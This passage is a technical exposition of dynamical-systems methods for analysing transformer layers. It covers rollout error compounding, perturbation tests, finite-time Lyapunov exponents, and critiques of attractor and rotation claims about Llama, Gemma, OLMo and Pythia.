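Tied networks are still useful for checking the methods of the earlier sections, because their rule is known. In bViT, any difference a test finds between layers is a false positive. In reViT, the feed-forward weights follow a known curve in depth, so one can check whether fitted coefficients that vary smoothly with depth also change, and at the right layers.

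## Running the equation through all layers and reading its stability

Most comparisons in the earlier sections start from the true state at every layer. A rollout starts from only the first true state and then runs the equation on its own predictions. This can fail badly, as it did with the three-block replacement for DINOv2, whose accuracy collapsed after one-step training. Even a good rollout does not show what happens to a state that leaves its usual path.

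### How one-step errors compound

Let r(l) be the error that the fitted rule for layer l makes when it starts from the true state, and let e(l) be the gap between the rollout and the network before that layer. For small gaps,

e(l+1) = M(l) e(l) + r(l),

where M(l) is the matrix of derivatives of the fitted rule. Each one-step error therefore passes through the fitted rules of all later layers. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction and multiplies the existing gap by a factor g, the final gap is:

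| Factor g per layer | After 12 layers | After 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 2.99 |

Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel. With g = 1, twelve of them add up to only about 0.035.

The factor g belongs to the fitted rule, so a rollout can diverge even where the network itself would recover. For example, the rule "step = −0.5x + 0.25x²" moves every state between 0 and 2 towards zero. But if an error takes the rollout to 2.5, the next four states are 2.81, 3.38, 4.55 and 7.46.

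### What to compare

The rollout can be checked by comparing its error in the final state with the distances between different inputs' final states, because much of each state's length may come from a vector that all inputs share. It also helps to fit a single regression from the first state to the last, with the same library and coordinates. If this regression predicts the final state much better than the rollout does, the layer-by-layer equation is losing information between the first state and the last. If both do badly, the first state probably doesn't contain the information needed to predict the last.

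This happens easily when the state is one token's vector. In a model that adds no position vector to its embeddings, every occurrence of "the" starts from the same point, so a deterministic equation without other inputs predicts the same path for all of them. One can supply the recorded additions from attention as inputs, but these depend on the token's true states and so help keep the rollout close to them. A rollout with these inputs is therefore an easier test and should be reported as one.

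The spread of the final states should be checked separately. A deterministic equation can at best predict the average final state for each starting point. If the starting points explain 60% of the variance in the final states, the rollout's spread should be √0.6, or 77%, of the real one. Noise should make up the difference, but it did not in Quemy's rollout.

To find out whether the errors matter to the network, replace its state at some layer with the rollout's state and let the remaining layers run. The increase in the language-modelling loss measures the damage. A fit in 16 coordinates does not supply the rest of the vector, and leaving the true values there would make the equation look better than it is. Three runs separate the effects:

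1. Use the true values in the 16 coordinates and the average state elsewhere.
2. Use the rollout's values in the 16 coordinates and the average state elsewhere.
3. Use the average state everywhere.

If the losses are 3.5, 3.7 and 7.0, the rollout loses about 6% of what these coordinates can contribute. If the first run already has a loss near 7.0, the test is a weak check of the equation, because the chosen coordinates contain little that the network uses.

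### Moving a state off its usual path

Suppose all recorded paths lie very close to one path m(l). Two quite different rules then fit the recordings:

- x(l+1) = x(l) + m(l+1) − m(l)
- x(l+1) = m(l+1) + 0.5 [x(l) − m(l)]

If we move the state one unit away from the path, the distance is still 1 after ten layers under the upper rule and about 0.001 under the lower one. Real recordings scatter around their average path, so a regression can estimate the response, but only in directions where the states vary.

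A perturbation test measures the response directly:

1. Run an input through the network and record its states.
2. Run it again, add a vector of length r to the state at one layer, and let the later layers run normally.
3. Subtract the two runs at every later layer.
4. Make the same change in the fitted equation and compare the differences in length and direction.

For small r, the response should double when r doubles. Testing several lengths shows where this stops and a linear description fails. Rounding sets a lower limit on the useful lengths. Jaca and colleagues found that in 16-bit arithmetic the response stopped shrinking at about 0.0005, the spacing between neighbouring numbers of typical size. Random vectors mostly point where no state goes, so differences between real states better show how the network responds to variation that occurs.

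### Why the eigenvalues of single layers mislead

If every layer applied the same matrix, its eigenvalues would settle the question of stability. When all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value, every perturbation eventually dies out. This is no longer true when the matrices differ. Take two layers, again writing matrices row by row:

A = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]], B = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5. If A and B alternate, the state (0, 1) goes to (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), (9, 2.13) and (4.5, 19.06). The product for one pair of layers is

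BA = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]],

whose largest eigenvalue is 4.49, so the state grows by a factor of √4.49 = 2.12 per layer.

| Calculation | Factor per layer | Over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of A or B | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the average, (A + B)/2 | 1.5 | 130 |
| True growth when A and B alternate | 2.12 | 8,150 |

A halves both coordinates and then adds twice the old second coordinate to the first. B does the same with the coordinates swapped, so when the two alternate, each layer enlarges what the other has just produced. If six copies of A come before six copies of B instead, no perturbation ends up longer than 0.14 times its original length, even though the layers, their eigenvalues and their average are the same.

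A and B are non-normal, meaning that their eigenvectors are not at right angles (A has only one eigenvector direction). Such a matrix can stretch some vectors even when its eigenvalues are small. Eigenvalues can also be misleading when the matrices are normal. For example, diag(2, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 2) each have an eigenvalue of 2, yet applying one after the other halves every state.

The same problem appears in real models. Repeated multiplication by one matrix turns almost any vector towards the matrix's leading eigenvector. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) tests for this effect in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. When weights differ between layers, the correlation with each layer's leading eigenvector stays low and does not rise with depth. The paper attributes this partly to the small gap between the two largest eigenvalues in most layers.

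### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

The replacement for eigenvalues is the product of the layers' derivatives along one actual path. Let J(l) be the Jacobian of layer l, which is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, computed at the state that arrives there. A small perturbation δ of the first state becomes Pδ at the end, with

P = J(N−1) ⋯ J(1) J(0).

The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of P are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. The finite-time Lyapunov exponents are

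λ_i = (1/N) ln s_i.

For the alternating layers, λ₁ = 0.75 and λ₂ = −2.14, and e^0.75 is the factor of 2.12 per layer. Power iteration can find the largest exponent without the full matrix P, by repeatedly sending a vector forward through the derivatives and back.

The classical Lyapunov exponent is defined as a limit over infinitely many steps. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that this limit does not exist for a transformer, which has finitely many layers. Only the finite-time version applies, and it lacks some convenient properties of the limit.

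A network's largest Lyapunov exponent depends on the input. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, computed it for fully connected classifiers. In narrow, deep networks with two-dimensional inputs, the large exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the two classes. A 16-layer network for classifying handwritten digits misclassified inputs with larger exponents more often.

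As Storm and colleagues made the two-dimensional networks deeper, the total stretch s₁ on a ridge levelled off, because training only has to separate neighbouring inputs of different classes by a fixed amount. The exponent per layer must then fall roughly as 1/N, so we can't extrapolate an exponent measured in a 12-layer network to 48 layers.

The exponents also depend on the coordinates. Stretching some coordinates by a factor of 10 relative to others can change each exponent by up to (ln 10)/N, or 0.19 per layer in a 12-layer network. This change vanishes only as N grows. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a related effect in continuous depth, where different initial perturbations can give considerably different exponents over short times. A report should state the coordinates, the layers and the set of perturbations used.

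Finally, one has to multiply the layers' Jacobians for each input before averaging over inputs, because an average of different rotations shrinks vectors, as with the turning axes earlier. If a layer rotates perturbations by 60 degrees for half of the inputs and by −60 degrees for the other half, the average Jacobian halves their length, and 12 such layers would seem to shrink them to 0.0002 of their original length. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open language models and found that the average had different singular values from the individual matrices.

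### Fixed points, attractors and cycles over a few dozen maps

Terms such as "attractor" describe what happens when the same rule is applied forever. A residual network has only a few dozen layers, each with a different rule, so these terms need weaker, testable definitions.

| Term | Meaning for one repeated rule | Testable version for different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | A state that the rule leaves unchanged | A state that every layer in a given range leaves nearly unchanged |
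| Attractor | A set that nearby states approach in the long run | Paths in a given region approach each other by a given factor over given layers |
| Periodic orbit | A path that returns to a state and so repeats | A near-return to an earlier state, with no promise of repetition |
| Chaos | Bounded motion with a positive exponent in the long run | Strong stretching of small differences over given layers |

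It is tempting to find the fixed point of each layer's fitted rule and treat the sequence as a moving attractor. The following rule shows what can go wrong:

x(l+1) = x(l) − 0.1 [x(l) − l].

If layer l were applied forever, it would pull the state to its fixed point, the value l. A path that starts at 0 reaches only 20.4 after 30 layers, when the fixed point is about 30. Yet the distance between any two paths shrinks to 4% of its original size over those layers, because they converge on a moving path about 10 units behind the fixed points.

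*Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) describes an attractor of a changing system as a family of sets, one for each time. To find a pullback attractor, one keeps the present time fixed and starts the system further and further in the past. In the example, this gives the single point l − 10 at each l. A network cannot start before its first layer, so even this definition doesn't literally apply to it, but the factor of 4% over 30 layers can be calculated without taking a limit.

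A state that returns to an earlier value does not have to repeat its path the way it would in an autonomous system, because a later layer can map the same state to a different next state. In networks that loop over the same block, a return would imply repetition, provided the block's computation does not depend on which pass it is. Farid's survey of about 200 papers lists no study that tests for periodic orbits over depth.

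### Attractor-like paths and rotations in Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether a displaced state in Llama 3.1 8B returns to its usual path. They projected the states of all layers onto two principal components and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, over that plane. They then replaced the state of one prompt with each grid point in turn, at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31, and followed it through the next 12 half-layers.

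After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths stayed closer to each other and to the undisturbed path. After changes at layer 0, they often ended far away. Changes at layer 31 had even more drastic effects, but that layer is at the end of the network, so the paths had almost no depth left to recover. Fernando and Guitchounts call the behaviour "attractor-like" and place it in the lower layers, although layer 0 showed no reliable return.

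The experiment supports finite-time contraction in two coordinates, for one prompt, from some of the middle layers. Several things keep it from supporting an attractor of the full state:

- The grid points have average values in all directions outside the plane, so the replacement also removes most of what the state contained about the prompt.
- A return in the plane does not imply a return in the other 4,094 dimensions.
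- If the other tokens keep their normal states, attention can feed information about the original path back in.

Justifying the term "attractor" here requires a contraction factor, which could be found by measuring the distance in all 4,096 coordinates and dividing it by the distance just after the change. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest adding noise or exchanging states between inputs as more realistic tests.

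In the same study, Fernando and Guitchounts report that individual coordinates trace unstable periodic orbits. For each of the 4,096 coordinates, they plotted the value against its slope across 64 half-layers and measured the curve's total rotation. The average was 10.74 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers.

But any curve of this kind tends to turn in one direction, because the curve moves right while the slope is positive and left while it is negative. If each slope is computed from the two neighbouring points, the same formula gives about 11 rotations on average for a random walk with 64 points. The measured 10.74 is therefore expected even without periodic motion. Shuffling is the wrong control because it can bring the count to zero by breaking the link between a value's slope and its next change. The result supports only the claim that the coordinates fluctuate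 from layer to layer.

### A product that few directions dominate

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) examined the layers' Jacobians in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 text samples. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. They interpret this as rotation at every depth, but a complex pair means that a layer would rotate some states if it ran repeatedly, and each layer runs only once. If one layer turns a plane by 90 degrees and the next turns it back, both have complex eigenvalues but there is no overall rotation. The percentage is also unremarkable, because a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has on average only about 51 real eigenvalues, with the other 99% in complex pairs.

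The product of Jacobians gives more information about the whole network. Its effective rank is the number of directions that share the squared singular values, weighted by how evenly they share them. In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone but 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers, out of a possible 4,096. In Gemma, the product of all 42 layers had an effective rank of 5.9. Training produces most of this concentration. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards.

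An experiment suggests that non-normality is the cause. Any matrix becomes triangular in a suitable orthonormal basis, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and its non-normal part above the diagonal. In A, the non-normal part is the entry 2. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied this part of every layer's matrix by a factor c, kept the eigenvalues fixed and recomputed the product.

| Model | c = 0 | c = 1 (trained) | c = 2 |
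|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The two-layer example behaves the same way. Without the entries of 2, both layers halve every state, and the product scales both directions equally. With them, BA stretches one direction 322 times as much as the other, and the effective rank falls from 2 to almost 1. The size of the non-normal parts alone doesn't explain the effect in Llama, because replacing them with random matrices of the same size raised the effective rank to 216.

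This is good evidence that the eigenvalues of single layers don't capture what matters for the whole network, and it supports the term "finite-time stretching concentrated in a few directions". Fernando and Guitchounts make the stronger claim that only about seven input directions survive. But a low effective rank can also arise when a few directions grow strongly while the rest stay unchanged. If a product stretches one of 4,096 directions a hundredfold and leaves the others unchanged, the effective rank is about 20, even though no direction has been lost.

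The table also uses each layer's average Jacobian, so variation between texts may lower the effective rank, as in the example with opposite rotations. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a 2025 study by Golden that found a similar concentration in Llama 3.2 3B using a different kind of linearisation, which makes it less likely that averaging explains the whole effect. Finding the effective rank for a typical text would require multiplying each text's Jacobians separately, with its other tokens present, because the Jacobians used here describe a token that attends only to itself.

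Jacobs and colleagues' "angular attractors" in DINOv2 concern only the direction of the state, so they don't imply that the full vectors approach each other.

### Growth, plateau and contraction

Jaca and colleagues followed small perturbations of one token through the layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The difference between the perturbed and unperturbed states grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. The same pattern appeared in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

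In the level stretch, the size of the response was proportional to the initial size r raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Any smooth map gives a power of 1 for small enough perturbations, so this result shows that the product of Jacobians describes the response at these sizes. The power is not a Lyapunov exponent and does not measure whether the differences grow.

They also measured the parts of a layer separately. At every layer, the feed-forward network and attention each amplify perturbations in at least one direction. For perturbations of the whole token table, attention's largest amplification factor also grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Normalisation works against this by removing the part of a perturbation that only lengthens the state and dividing the rest by a number proportional to the state's length. A longer state therefore passes smaller perturbations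 to the next attention or feed-forward block. This may partly explain why differences grow most in the early layers, where states are usually short.

The measurements support finite-time growth followed by finite-time contraction. They track the absolute size of the difference, so even where that size stays level, the difference can be shrinking relative to the state if the state keeps getting longer. The paper's title, *Chaos in reason*, refers to the horizontal trajectory along the generated text, where most pairs of runs stay together until they choose different tokens and then separate abruptly. Neither that separation nor the finite-time growth makes the passage through the layers chaotic.

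### Stronger layers, less aligned directions

Farid computed finite-time exponents for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M at several stages of training, using eight 16-token prompts and perturbing the complete table of vectors. The exponent for a single layer is the logarithm of its largest stretching factor minus the growth of the state's length. The exponent for the whole network is ln s₁ divided by the number of layers, with no growth subtracted.

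| Quantity | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer exponent, averaged over layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole network, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In Pythia-160M, the average single-layer exponent corresponds to a factor of 1.8 before training and 8.8 afterwards. The exponent for the whole network changes much less. In Pythia-70M, the whole-network exponent settled within the first 3% of training, while the single-layer exponents were still rising at the end.

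The alignment κ explains the difference. It is ln s₁ for the whole network divided by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' largest factors, and it equals 1 if each layer turns the direction it stretches most into the direction the next layer stretches most. κ is 1 when A and B alternate. When A follows A, κ is 0.47 because the second layer mostly shrinks what the first enlarged. Training lowered κ in both Pythia models.

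Fernando and Guitchounts found independent evidence for this. In trained Llama, the 64 dominant output directions of one layer overlap with the 64 dominant input directions of the next no more than random ones would. This is compatible with the aligned weight matrices that Jeong and colleagues found, because Jeong and colleagues compared inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs.

Farid's measurements support the idea that training makes each layer more expansive but the whole network only moderately more so. However, they cover two small models, and the largest factor by which a perturbation can grow does not describe how a typical perturbation behaves.

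A depth equation can greatly overestimate how much a network stretches a perturbation if it overstates the alignment between layers. By the figures for trained Pythia-160M, the whole network stretches its most sensitive direction about a thousandfold, but the same layers would stretch it by a factor of about 5 × 10¹³ if they were perfectly aligned. An equation in a few coordinates is especially likely to overstate the alignment, because two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.25 in 16 dimensions and only 0.04 in 768. The product of the fitted rules' Jacobians should therefore be compared with the network's own response, measured by perturbing the same coordinates in the network and reading the change in them at the end.
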